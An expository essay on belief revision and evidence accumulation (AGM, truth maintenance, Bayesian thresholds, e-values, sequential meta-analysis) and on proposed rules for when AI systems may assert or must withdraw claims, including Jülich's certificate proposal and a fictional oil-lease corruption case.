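In Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample to Recovery, a reader believes a book that says Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells her that the book is a novel, and she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. She should now believe only that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for this was the novel.

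The formal reason is that the first change leaves a conditional in the belief set. Let s be "Cleopatra had a son" and d be "Cleopatra had a daughter". The reader removes s∨d, and s with it, and Recovery requires that adding s∨d back restores s. That is possible only if the contracted set still contains (s∨d)→s, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". The reader has no evidence for this conditional apart from the novel, but it was in her original belief set because it follows from s.

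In a second case, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. New information leads her to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she also gives up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later she learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, her new beliefs include everything that would follow from adding "George is a criminal" back. By Recovery, adding it back restores the belief that he is a mass murderer, so she cannot come to believe that George is a shoplifter without also concluding that he is a mass murderer.

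These cases differ from the dollar case in why the belief returned. The reader got a weaker claim from a different source, rather than learning that the novel was a history book after all. AGM's operations take only a sentence as input, so they cannot treat the two situations differently.

Logicians have tried to weaken Recovery while still stopping people from discarding more than they need to. One candidate, core-retainment, allows a person to drop a belief only if it helps in some way to imply the unwanted sentence. On belief sets, core-retainment entails Recovery, even though it looks weaker. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement has won general acceptance.

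### Keeping track of what was learned directly

A more promising remedy is to store only the sentences that a person holds independently of the others. These form a *belief base*, A, and her full set of beliefs is Cn(A), the logical consequences of A. Derived beliefs are not stored separately, so they disappear when the base no longer implies them.

In Cleopatra's case the base is {s, d}. Each sentence implies s∨d, so giving up s∨d means removing both, which leaves the base empty. The conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" is lost too, because it was never in the base. When the reliable source reports that she had a child, the reader adds s∨d, which alone implies neither s nor d. Removing s∨d and adding it back has not restored the old beliefs, so Recovery fails here, as it should.

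A different postulate, Relevance, prevents needless removals from the base. When a person contracts the base so that it no longer implies p, they may drop a sentence q only if q helps to imply p. More exactly, there must be a set that contains the contracted base, is contained in the original base, and does not imply p but would if q were added.

Belief bases also distinguish between people whose belief sets are the same. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). Abe learned the two facts separately, so his base is {p, q}. Bob learned p and also that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy exactly when her party supports it, so his base is {p, p↔q}. They would give the same answers to any question about the subsidy and the vote. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects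 Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it.

Two AI systems could give the same answers to every question about a drug and still react differently when a journal retracts a trial. Their current answers do not show which evidence those answers depend on, so experimenters have to remove evidence and see what changes.

### New information and a changed world

AGM assumes that the world stays the same while the evidence about it changes. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that changes in the world require a separate operation, *update*, for which the AGM postulates "must be drastically modified". Their example of an update is the database instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%".

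The difference between revision and update is clearest when both operations take in the same sentence. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book on the table, she should revise her beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells her instead that a book has been put there since, she should update her beliefs without drawing any conclusion about the magazine, because the book may have been put next to it.

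AGM's Vacuity postulate gives the wrong result in the second case. "There is a book on the table" is compatible with everything the agent believed, so under Vacuity she simply adds it, and it follows that there is no magazine. To update properly, she has to work out what each situation she considered possible would have become. If the table held only a magazine, it now holds both items. If it held only a book, there is still no magazine, so she is left unsure whether a magazine is there.

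Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching a time to each sentence. The agent starts with "exactly one of the two is on the table" at time t₁. A revision adds "there is a book" at t₁, which rules out a magazine at t₁. An update adds the same sentence at a later time t₂, which leaves open which of the two was there at t₁. A system can then store "the Chrysler Building is the tallest building" for June 1930 and "the Empire State Building is the tallest building" for June 1931 without contradiction. For the October multiplication algorithm, a system must both revise the mathematical verdict and update the claim about which algorithm is the best known.

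These times mark the period for which a claim is valid. A system also needs the record date, because a claim about June may rest on what people knew in June or on what they found out in December. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo also had to represent time explicitly when they modelled legislation, because a change made today can alter the law for last year.

The distinction between revision and update has held up better than the postulates that Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed for update. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) shows that their notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten concrete update operations and found that most of them violate most of the postulates. They concluded that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable.

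### When one revision follows another

The AGM postulates govern a single change. They constrain the step from K to K∗p but say little about how the next step should depend on it, and evidence about a drug or a theorem may arrive every week. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further conditions in 1997. Suppose a person's beliefs are K, she learns p, and she then learns q:

- **DP1.** If q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. A more exact report makes the vaguer one before it redundant.
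- **DP2.** If q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. A report that contradicts an earlier one cancels it completely.
- **DP3.** If K∗q contains p, so does (K∗p)∗q. If q alone would leave her believing p, hearing p first does no harm.
- **DP4.** If K∗q does not contain ¬p, neither does (K∗p)∗q. Hearing p first cannot make q count against p.

One can picture these conditions by ranking possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, from most to least plausible. When a person revises by p, the most plausible worlds in which p is true become the most plausible overall. Darwiche and Pearl propose that revision should preserve the order among the p-worlds and the order among the other worlds. Relative to the others, the p-worlds may only rise or stay where they are.

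DP2 has an awkward result for published evidence. Suppose a report states that a drug lowers blood pressure and that the trial enrolled 400 patients, and a reader with no earlier views takes in both facts as one sentence. A later report states that the drug does not lower blood pressure. This contradicts the earlier sentence as a whole, so DP2 requires her to believe only what she would have believed from the later report alone. She therefore loses her belief about the number of patients, although nobody had questioned it. If she had stored the two facts separately, DP2 would not have forced her to drop that belief. The way a system divides a document into claims can therefore affect how much it loses when one of them turns out to be false.

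The conditions allow several policies. Lexicographic revision moves every p-world ahead of every non-p-world, while minimal revision promotes only the most plausible p-worlds. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) reviews work by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets showing that lexicographic revision can, under suitable assumptions, serve as a universal method for tracking the truth from a stream of evidence, but that minimal revision in general cannot. Someone who changes as little as possible at each step may keep a mistake that a bolder learner would have corrected.

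Aravanis models the training of small neural networks with binary inputs and outputs as a sequence of revisions and contractions that fit Darwiche and Pearl's approach. His result describes how training changes a network's overall behaviour, but it does not identify which changes in the weights came from a single retracted paper.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Before AGM, computer scientists had built programs that recorded the reasons for beliefs. Jon Doyle designed the best known of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He described it briefly in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (1978) and published the standard account in 1979.

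The program represents each belief as a node and each reason as a justification. A node is IN if it has a valid justification and OUT if it has none. Doyle stressed that this distinction "is not that of true and false". A claim and its negation are both OUT when neither has a valid justification.

The usual kind of justification has two lists of nodes, and it is valid when every node on the first list is IN and every node on the second is OUT. If both lists are empty, the node it supports is a premise and always IN. If the second list has entries, the node it supports is an assumption, which the program accepts only while those entries are OUT, so a new fact that brings one of them IN can remove an old belief.

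When a new justification arrives, the program works through these steps:

1. It stores the justification with the node it supports.
2. It checks whether the justification is valid. If so, and if the node was OUT, it marks the node IN and records the justification as its current support.
3. It follows the stored justifications to every node that depends on the one that changed, and checks those again. Some gain support. Others lose it, because something on their second list has just come IN.
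4. For each node that has lost its current support, it looks for another valid justification. The node stays IN if there is one and goes OUT if there is none, and the program passes the change on to whatever depends on that node.
5. If a node that represents a contradiction comes IN, it traces the support backwards to the assumptions responsible, records that they cannot all hold together, and makes one of them go OUT.

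Support for a claim must never be circular. Suppose a review article bases its conclusion on a textbook, and the textbook's next edition cites the review. If the original study disappears, the review and the textbook still support each other. Doyle's program requires a chain of reasons that ends in premises or assumptions, so it would mark both OUT, whereas a system that only counted pages agreeing with the claim would keep it.

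### Two trials for one conclusion

Suppose two separate trials each find that a drug lowers blood pressure. A truth maintenance system has a node C for "the drug lowers blood pressure" and a node D for "the drug does not lower blood pressure". C has two justifications, one requiring "trial 1 is reliable" and the other "trial 2 is reliable", while D has none. The system treats a published trial as reliable as long as the node "this trial is unreliable" is OUT, and a journal's retraction notice justifies bringing that node IN.

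| Event | Trial 1 is reliable | Trial 2 is reliable | C: the drug works | D: it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials appear | IN | IN | IN | OUT |
| The journal retracts trial 1 | OUT | IN | IN | OUT |
| The journal retracts trial 2 | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT |

After the first retraction, the program looks for other support for C and finds trial 2, so C stays IN. After the second, it finds no other support, and C goes OUT. D stays OUT throughout, because losing two trials that favoured the drug is not evidence that the drug fails, so the system withdraws the claim without denying it.

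If the journal then cancels its notice about trial 1, the program labels both that trial and C as IN again, because it never deleted the justification linking them. An old conclusion returns when its own source is reinstated, as with the paper here, but not when another source supports a weaker claim, as in the Cleopatra example.

The result depends on someone recording the reasons correctly. If both trials used the same patient records, each should depend on a further node, "the records are genuine", so that evidence of fabrication would remove both at once. The program also labels C as IN whether two trials support it or only one. A doctor would be less confident after the first retraction, and representing that requires numerical degrees of support.

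A belief base gives the same result. Let t₁ and t₂ be "trial 1 is reliable" and "trial 2 is reliable", and let c be the conclusion. The base is {t₁, t₂, t₁→c, t₂→c}. Removing t₁ leaves t₂ and t₂→c, which still imply c. Removing t₂ as well leaves only the two conditionals, which imply neither c nor ¬c.

An AGM belief set does not guarantee this, because nothing in it marks c as derived. Since two trials support c, it would reasonably be more entrenched than either trial. Removing a belief leaves every more entrenched belief in place, so c correctly survives the loss of trial 1. But c also survives the loss of trial 2, unless somebody has lowered its rank in the meantime. The person then believes that the drug works without any trial to support that belief, and she has not violated any AGM postulate.

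### Where AGM fits published evidence and where it doesn't

AGM precisely distinguishes withdrawing a claim from denying it, and developers can test a system against its postulates. But as a rule for systems that read the public record, it has three weaknesses: it always accepts new information, doesn't account for where that information came from, and keeps no history.

The Success postulate requires a system to accept all new information, even when it is false, so a system that reads a forged retraction notice has to believe it. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) defends the AGM postulates as standards for rational change, so a person who violates one is irrational and does not show that the postulate is wrong. This is hard to accept for Success, since it is sensible to distrust an anonymous post. A better defence is that AGM covers only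 what happens after a person has decided to believe something, though this leaves the decision about credibility outside the theory.

Logicians have brought that decision into the theory with *non-prioritised* revision, in which new information does not automatically win:

- Semi-revision adds the new sentence to a belief base and then restores consistency by dropping whatever is least valuable, which may be the new sentence itself.
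- Screened revision, due to Makinson, protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them.
- Credibility-limited revision accepts an input only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences.
- Selective revision can accept part of an input, for example that a journal has raised concerns about a trial but not that its data are fake.

Each of these models requires someone to decide what counts as valuable, protected or credible, and they can get it wrong. If a developer in June 2026 had put the consensus on integer multiplication into the protected core, the system would have rejected the October algorithm however good the proof was. A core of logical and procedural rules is safer than a core of scientific conclusions, even very well-established ones.

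Credibility-limited revision also attaches credibility to sentences, although reliability varies by source. The same sentence, "Trial 1 was fabricated", deserves belief if the journal announces it and doubt if an unknown account posts it. Camargo notes that AGM records only p, not the fact that somebody reported it. A system can avoid this problem by storing the report as one belief ("the journal announced on 3 December that trial 1 was fabricated") and deriving the claim from it on the assumption that the source is reliable. It can then satisfy Success by accepting that each report was made, without having to accept the claim reported. If the source later proves untrustworthy, the claims that rested on it go OUT, but the record of what it announced remains.

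Almeida and Casals describe three kinds of operators for repeated belief change. Some keep no record of how the present beliefs arose, some keep a full history, and most keep a partial record that is not enough to undo an earlier change. Retractions often require undoing an earlier change, because a system may absorb a paper in 2023 and make thousands of other changes before a journal withdraws it in 2026. For a system that has to honour retractions, a full history justifies the extra storage.

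Truth maintenance records reasons and so avoids much of this, but it has no good way to choose between conflicting ones. Suppose a third trial finds that the drug has no effect. C and D are now both IN, which is a contradiction, and the program has to reject an assumption. Doyle's procedure does not require it to weigh the trials, so it might reject both older trials and keep the new one. Almeida and Casals observe that justifications record which beliefs follow from which but do not rank them, and that the early systems chose between assumptions largely by rules of thumb. They propose using AGM as the specification and the older programs as the implementation. The stored justifications would show which groups of beliefs imply an unwanted claim, and a ranking would determine which member of each group to drop.

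Johan de Kleer's later variant, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, labels each belief with every set of assumptions that would support it. In the example, C would have the labels {trial 1} and {trial 2}. A developer could then list all the verdicts that rest on a single trial before anyone retracts it.

Some working software exists, but Almeida and Casals call implementations that combine the theory with practical efficiency "still relatively rare". Their main examples are Tweety, a program library that includes AGM-style revision and contraction, and tools that repair ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field such as medicine. When an ontology contains a contradiction, these tools find the smallest groups of statements that cause it and help the person editing it decide which statements to remove. Some run as plug-ins for Protégé, a widely used ontology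 editor.

Exact revision is slow in the worst case, so large systems have to approximate it, and the approximations may not satisfy the postulates. The survey also found no systematic comparison of truth maintenance with modern logic solvers. The largest gap is that every method here that handles retraction well starts from separate sentences with recorded reasons, and a language model's weights contain no such list. Almeida and Casals count identifying, extracting and changing a network's beliefs among the field's new problems. Until someone solves them, developers can apply these methods to claims and documents stored outside the model, where each can carry its source and date.

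## How much evidence is enough when the evidence keeps arriving

Probability can express the support for a claim as a number, which truth maintenance does not do. The simplest rule is to assert a claim while its probability, given the public record, is at or above some threshold, and to withdraw it when the probability falls below.

### Three studies and a retraction

Bayes' rule, which earlier gave the odds on a theorem after its proof failed, also handles a series of studies:

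odds after a study = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the study's result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/4.

Suppose a system starts at even odds and may assert a claim once its probability reaches 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Three independent studies appear, each favouring the claim 3 to 1, and then a journal retracts one of them.

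| Event | Odds | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No studies yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | No verdict |
| First study | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | No verdict |
| Second study | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | No verdict |
| Third study | 27 to 1 | 0.964 | Assert |
| The journal retracts one study | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | Withdraw |

At a probability of 0.90, the system is far from being entitled to deny the claim, which by the same standard requires a probability of 0.05 or less. That would take five new studies, each favouring the opposite conclusion 3 to 1, since four would only bring the odds to 1 to 9. If instead the journal also retracted the other two studies, the odds would return to even. Retractions can push a claim below its starting point if contrary studies remain on the record, as happened with starch infusions for critically ill patients. They can also do so if the retraction is itself evidence against the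 claim, for example because people seldom fabricate data they could have collected honestly.

The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who begins at 1 to 4 reaches only 27 to 4 after all three studies, a probability of 0.87, which is too low to assert the claim. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, tells reviewers who use Bayesian methods to check how far their results depend on such assumptions. A developer should do the same before letting a system state a verdict without qualification.

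Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the studies are independent. If two of them analysed the same patient records, in the extreme case the second adds nothing, so its ratio is 1 and the three papers together give only 9 to 1. The system would then have had no right to assert the claim even before the retraction. If the datasets only partly overlap, the odds reach 19 to 1 only if the second paper contributes a factor of at least 2.1. Cochrane's standards forbid a similar mistake in trials with several treatment groups, because counting participants twice "increases precision spuriously". If the shared records turn out to be fabricated, only the third study still counts and the probability falls to 0.75.

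### Lotteries and stakes

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows why philosophers distrust any threshold. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so a system with a threshold of 0.99 may accept of each ticket that it will lose. If the system may also accept whatever follows from what it accepts, it must conclude that no ticket will win, which contradicts its information that one will. Any threshold below 1 leads to the same contradiction if the lottery is large enough.

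Ordinary claims raise the same difficulty. Fourteen independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, have less than an even chance of all being true. An AGM belief set contains every logical consequence of its claims, including their conjunction, so a probability threshold cannot in general determine which claims belong in the set.

Kyburg responded by giving up the step that combines accepted claims. This works for a chatbot that answers separate questions, but one that writes a long argument from fourteen such claims has to assess the conclusion separately. Richard Jeffrey preferred to drop acceptance and keep only the probabilities. A system that followed him would never assert anything flatly, and its users would have to decide what probability is enough. Williamson's own lottery argument counts against any probability threshold.

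Even people who accept thresholds have no reason to use 0.95 everywhere. Suppose a user gains G when a system asserts a true claim instead of withholding it, and loses L when the claim is false. Asserting a claim with probability p is worthwhile when

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (L + G).

If a false assertion does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold for asserting a claim is a probability of 0.95. A ratio of 4 lowers it to 0.80, and a ratio of 99 raises it to 0.99. The probability of 0.964 from the three studies might therefore justify an unqualified answer to a curious reader but not to a doctor choosing a dose. A chatbot can ask what depends on its answer, but a published verdict gives both readers the same wording. A developer who has to choose one threshold for everybody should set it for the readers whom a false claim would harm most, and accept that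 others will get fewer useful claims.

### Why repeated tests mislead

Published studies usually report a significance test instead of a likelihood ratio. The test assumes a null hypothesis, typically that a treatment has no effect, and gives a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis is true. Researchers who test once and declare an effect if p is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no effect. If they test again as data arrive, each additional test increases the overall chance of a false alarm.

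In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the risk grows, in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, give these rounded figures:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
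| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Twenty independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The figure here is lower because each look includes all the earlier data. The risk grows when the system tests the claim again as new data arrive and goes by the latest result each time, but answering a thousand users between studies adds no risk because the data are the same.

Researchers often work this way without seeing the problem. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on the benefits of "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed the conclusion. Her team had tested about 25 participants, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking for an effect along the way. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at whether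 their results were significant.

### Stricter tests while data are few

One remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold for each test. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that testing the data ten times as they accumulate raises the false alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% for each test brings it back to 5%, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. But researchers have to plan the number of tests in advance.

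Trial sequential analysis extends this idea to meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. The analyst chooses acceptable error rates and an effect size worth detecting, calculates how many participants a single trial would need, and raises that number to allow for differences between trials. She then adds the trials in chronological order. After each one, she compares the pooled result with a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as the number of participants approaches the target. Another boundary shows when an effect of the chosen size has become unlikely.

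Wetterslev and colleagues apply the method to four trials of cooling comatose patients to 33–34 °C after cardiac arrest. The pooled result was barely significant at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death from 0.70 to 1.00. For ten years, international guidelines recommended cooling and nobody ran another trial comparing it with no temperature control. Yet the trials had enrolled fewer than half the participants the method required, and the adjusted interval, 0.63 to 1.12, did not rule out an increase in deaths. The pooled result was no longer significant once it included a fifth trial.

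Wetterslev and colleagues call the earlier result a false positive. They advocate the method and took part in the fifth trial, which compared 33 °C with 36 °C and so did not test cooling against leaving patients' temperature alone. The case also exposes a weakness in the method, which is that the required number of participants can rise as evidence arrives. It rose from 977 to 2,040 once the fifth trial was in, because the trials now differed more from one another.

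### Evidence as winnings from a bet

E-values do not need a target. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like a gambler's payout from a stake of 1 against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, she cannot expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence against it. If she bets her whole payout on each new study, the payouts from the studies are multiplied together.

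A likelihood ratio is an e-value. Let p(x) be the probability of result x if the claim is false, and q(x) its probability if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the expected ratio is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

The gambler's winnings in the three-study example are therefore 3, 9 and 27. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often such winnings mislead. If Eₜ is the running total after t studies and the null hypothesis is true,

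P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

With α at 0.05, the threshold is 20, and a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it, no matter how many studies appear or why people stop running them. The total of 27 is above the threshold. If two of the studies share a dataset, their e-values cannot safely be multiplied, but their average is still an e-value. That average is 3, so the total becomes 3 × 3 = 9, which is below the threshold.

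The inequality also limits how often repeated looks at the evidence can lead a system using the Bayesian rule to assert a false claim. A system that starts at even odds needs a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 0.95, and if the claim is false, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is at most 1 in 19. A system that starts at 9 to 1 needs a ratio of only about 2.1, and the limit rises to 9 in 19, or 47%. That is acceptable if nine in ten such claims are true. Ramdas and colleagues similarly argue that planned peeking does no harm to a Bayesian whose starting odds express real beliefs held before seeing the data, but that convenient default choices can cause serious problems.

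The threshold of 1/α can be stricter than necessary. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), an analyst who commits in advance to a final number of looks at the data can use a lower threshold, but she may lose the guarantee if she keeps looking after that. Nobody knows when studies of a drug will stop appearing, so a system that follows the public record should rarely use the lower threshold.

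### Reviews that never close

ter Schure and Grünwald (2021), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, applied this approach to meta-analyses that reviewers can update at any time. In its simplest form the change is small. A conventional 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, and an ALL-IN interval extends about three. ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, illustrate it with seven trials of whether the BCG tuberculosis vaccine protected healthcare workers from COVID-19. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, and the ALL-IN interval ran from 0.76 to 1.27. The conventional interval would have been 0.83 to 1.16.

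The wider interval holds at every update simultaneously, even when early results influence which trials researchers run next. Reviewers can also use unfinished trials. By the end of 2020, interim data from two BCG trials had ruled out a clinically relevant benefit, before any trial had finished.

The method's drawback is a lower chance of detecting real effects. ter Schure and colleagues advise against it where no updates are likely, as with the trials of tecovirimat for mpox after the outbreak ended. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, add that continuous data sharing is demanding and that only one project has fully implemented ALL-IN.

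Cochrane discourages all such corrections for a review's main conclusions. *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?*, the statement of its expert panel (Schmid and Chandler), argues that each analysis should be judged on its own merit, whatever earlier analyses found. It adds that reviewers do not control which trials appear and that readers have different priorities. The point about control is a weak objection to ALL-IN, which does not require control over the trials. The other arguments are sound for a review that reports an estimate with its uncertainty and leaves the decision to the reader, but a system that says "the drug works" has already made that decision. *Living systematic reviews* (2017) makes a similar distinction, saying that standard methods may be enough for presenting the current evidence but that people who base decisions on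 it may need more caution. A developer can therefore have a system report dated estimates without correction, or have it make flat assertions that must pass the stricter test.

### Verdicts that flip

Suppose the odds on a claim are 27 to 1 and a small study favours the opposite conclusion 2 to 1. The probability drops to 0.931, and a system with a single threshold of 0.95 withdraws the claim. A month later another small study favours the claim 2 to 1, and the system asserts it again. The evidence has hardly changed, but the system has changed its answer twice, and anyone who asked for corrections has received two notices.

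*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) offers a partial solution for experiments that compare two versions of a product. Experimenters declare a result only if it is significant at several checks of the data, which allows a less strict test at each check. This filters out results that reach significance only briefly, but it delays the verdict and gives no rule for when to withdraw it.

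A system can instead use separate thresholds, for example asserting a claim at 0.95 and withdrawing it only below 0.85. It would then have asserted the claim throughout. However, it may go on asserting a claim that has almost a 15% chance of being false, whereas a single threshold of 0.95 would have limited that chance to 5%. Its assertions also depend on its history. At 0.90, a system that asserted the claim last year still asserts it, while a newly built system with the same evidence does not. A single threshold treats the two systems alike but leads to more reversals.

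The gap between the thresholds should reflect the loss from withdrawing a claim. If a true assertion gains 1 and a false one loses 19, keeping a claim at probability p until the next review has an expected value of p − 19(1 − p), which is 0 at 0.95 and −2 at 0.85. A lower threshold of 0.85 makes sense if withdrawing the claim would lose about 2 through notices and confusion. But that loss happens once, while a claim that stays at 0.86 loses 1.8 on average at every review, so by the second review keeping it has lost more than withdrawing it would have. A developer who uses two thresholds should therefore limit how long a claim may remain between them, or have the system say "probably" in the meantime.

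A system that uses e-values still needs a rule for withdrawing claims. Ville's inequality concerns the highest total the evidence ever reaches, and *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) uses that peak to derive a p-value that never rises. If three contrary studies brought the odds in the example from 27 to 1 back to even, the peak would still be 27. The guarantee about false alarms would still hold, but the system should not assert the claim at even odds. It can use the peak to help decide when to first make a claim, but it has to use the current odds to decide whether to keep making it.

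A system should treat retractions differently from new contrary studies. Suppose it asserts a claim at a probability of 0.95 and withdraws it below 0.85. In the opening example, it would keep its claim at 0.90 after the journal retracted a study, although the valid evidence had never justified asserting it. The system should instead replay the record without the retracted study. The odds then go from 1 to 3 to 9 and never reach 19, the equivalent of 0.95, so the system withdraws the claim. The lower threshold should protect only claims that would have reached the upper one without the retracted work.

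## Proposed licensing rules for what AI systems may assert

A probability threshold sets how much support a claim needs, but users must still trust the developer's choice of evidence and calculations. Two papers from 2026 propose requiring AI systems to show the evidence for their claims. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Michael Jülich of the Munich firm aihorizon R&D argues that a system should give an unqualified answer to a high-stakes question only if outsiders can check and challenge the evidence for it. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) proposes that the evidence should determine how strong and how broad a scientific claim may be. Both proposals are theoretical, and neither paper reports results from a deployed system.

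### A certificate for every flat verdict

Jülich's rule covers outputs that can affect public debate, legal status, health, liberty or similar basic interests. In these areas, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a *certificate*, a record of its grounds that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "undetermined". This is stricter than Lackey's norm of reasonable belief, because a system with excellent grounds would still have to withhold its verdict if outsiders could not examine them.

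The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement has no truth value until somebody proves or refutes it. For example, Brouwer would not accept that the digit 7 either does or doesn't appear infinitely often in the decimals of π until someone settles the question. Jülich applies this restriction only to speech. His three statuses (asserted, denied and undetermined) describe what the system is entitled to say, not whether the claim is true.

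A system's right to assert a verdict depends on an evidential standard, any numerical thresholds, and a time index, t. The operator must declare the standard and any thresholds. The index is the verdict's record date, which marks the state of the public record. As t advances, a system can gain or lose the right to assert a verdict even if the model hasn't changed.

A certificate has to pass three tests. An auditor must be able to check it, including its sources, assumptions and dates. It must fit the case, which a genuine committee report about a different lease would not. And it must settle the question under the declared standard, since evidence that merely favours one answer is not enough. The system may assert a claim when it has such a certificate for the claim and none against it, and may deny the claim in the opposite situation. In all other situations it must answer "undetermined"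 and give at least one of five reasons:

- *Evidence:* the public record contains too little to justify either verdict.
- *Adequacy:* a certificate fails a requirement such as provenance or fit, or nobody has a defensible way to break the claim into parts that people can check.
- *Model:* the system's calculated bounds do not settle a comparison.
- *Compute:* the system reached its limit on time or computing power before it found a certificate, although one may exist.
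- *Conflict:* adequate certificates support both answers.

A user can see from the reason what might change the status. For example, new documents could help in the first case, and a larger computing budget could help in the fourth.

### The secretary and the oil leases

Jülich illustrates the rule with a fictional case loosely based on the Teapot Dome bribery scandal of the 1920s. A cabinet secretary named Brat Fable has leased federal oil reserves on generous terms, and company executives are rumoured to have given him loans and gifts. Citizens ask a chatbot whether he engaged in serious corruption. The declared standard breaks this question into six conditions, and the chatbot may assert corruption only if it can name a specific official act and a specific transfer that together meet all six.

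One condition is that the transfer was worth at least $500,000. To judge this, the system needs a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the value. The condition holds if ℓ ≥ 500,000 and fails if u < 500,000. Otherwise, it is undetermined.

At first, incomplete records put the value between $300,000 and $800,000, so the condition is undetermined. The midpoint is $550,000, so a system that relied on a single best estimate might already have said the transfer was large enough. Then a congressional committee publishes a report, based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony, concluding that Fable accepted payments in exchange for favourable leases. The new records put the value between $760,000 and $840,000, and the condition holds across the whole range.

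The upper bound has risen by $40,000. Further calculation from the old records could only have narrowed the first range, so it could not have changed any verdict that those bounds settled. New records can change such a verdict, because they require a new valuation, which can fall partly outside the old range.

Jülich's example ends with the chatbot asserting corruption. The last column below adds a step he does not discuss, in which a court annuls the committee's finding, perhaps because a member had a financial interest in the outcome, but leaves the subpoenaed records valid.

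| Condition | Incomplete records | After the committee's report | After the annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable held office | Established | Established | Established |
| He awarded the leases | Established | Established | Established |
| The terms were below market | Open | Established | Established |
| He received the transfer | Open | Established | Established |
| It was worth at least $500,000 | Open ($300,000–800,000) | Established ($760,000–840,000) | Established ($760,000–840,000) |
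| It was in exchange for the leases | Open | Established | Open |
| **Status of the corruption claim** | **Undetermined** | **Asserted** | **Undetermined** |

The annulment removes the only ground for the exchange, so the chatbot must withdraw its assertion, mainly for lack of evidence. It must not deny the claim, because a denial needs its own certificate and the annulment doesn't provide one. The two retractions in the truth maintenance example had the same effect.

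Even a new court finding that this transfer had nothing to do with the leases might not justify denying the claim. The claim covers any favourable official act and any transfer to Fable within the declared scope, so the finding would have to rule out a link between any such act and any such transfer.

After the annulment, the system has to recheck each condition instead of restoring its earlier status, because the outcome also depends on what else the record contains. If a criminal court had independently established the exchange, the system could cite that judgment and keep its assertion. If the annulment also excluded the subpoenaed records, three more conditions would become open and the valuation would return to $300,000–800,000. If the records were still valid, the system could tell users that Fable received a transfer worth at least $760,000. Many users would draw their own conclusion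 from this, and a rule about explicit verdicts can do little to prevent that.

### What a yes-or-no system promises

A developer might prefer a system that always answers yes or no and always has a certificate. Jülich's *design lemma* states what this would take. Let p be a yes-or-no question about each case x in a declared scope. Suppose that a system

1. asserts or denies p(x) for every x in the scope, within its limits on time and computation, and
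2. has an adequate certificate for every verdict, which proves p(x) if the system asserts it and refutes p(x) if the system denies it.

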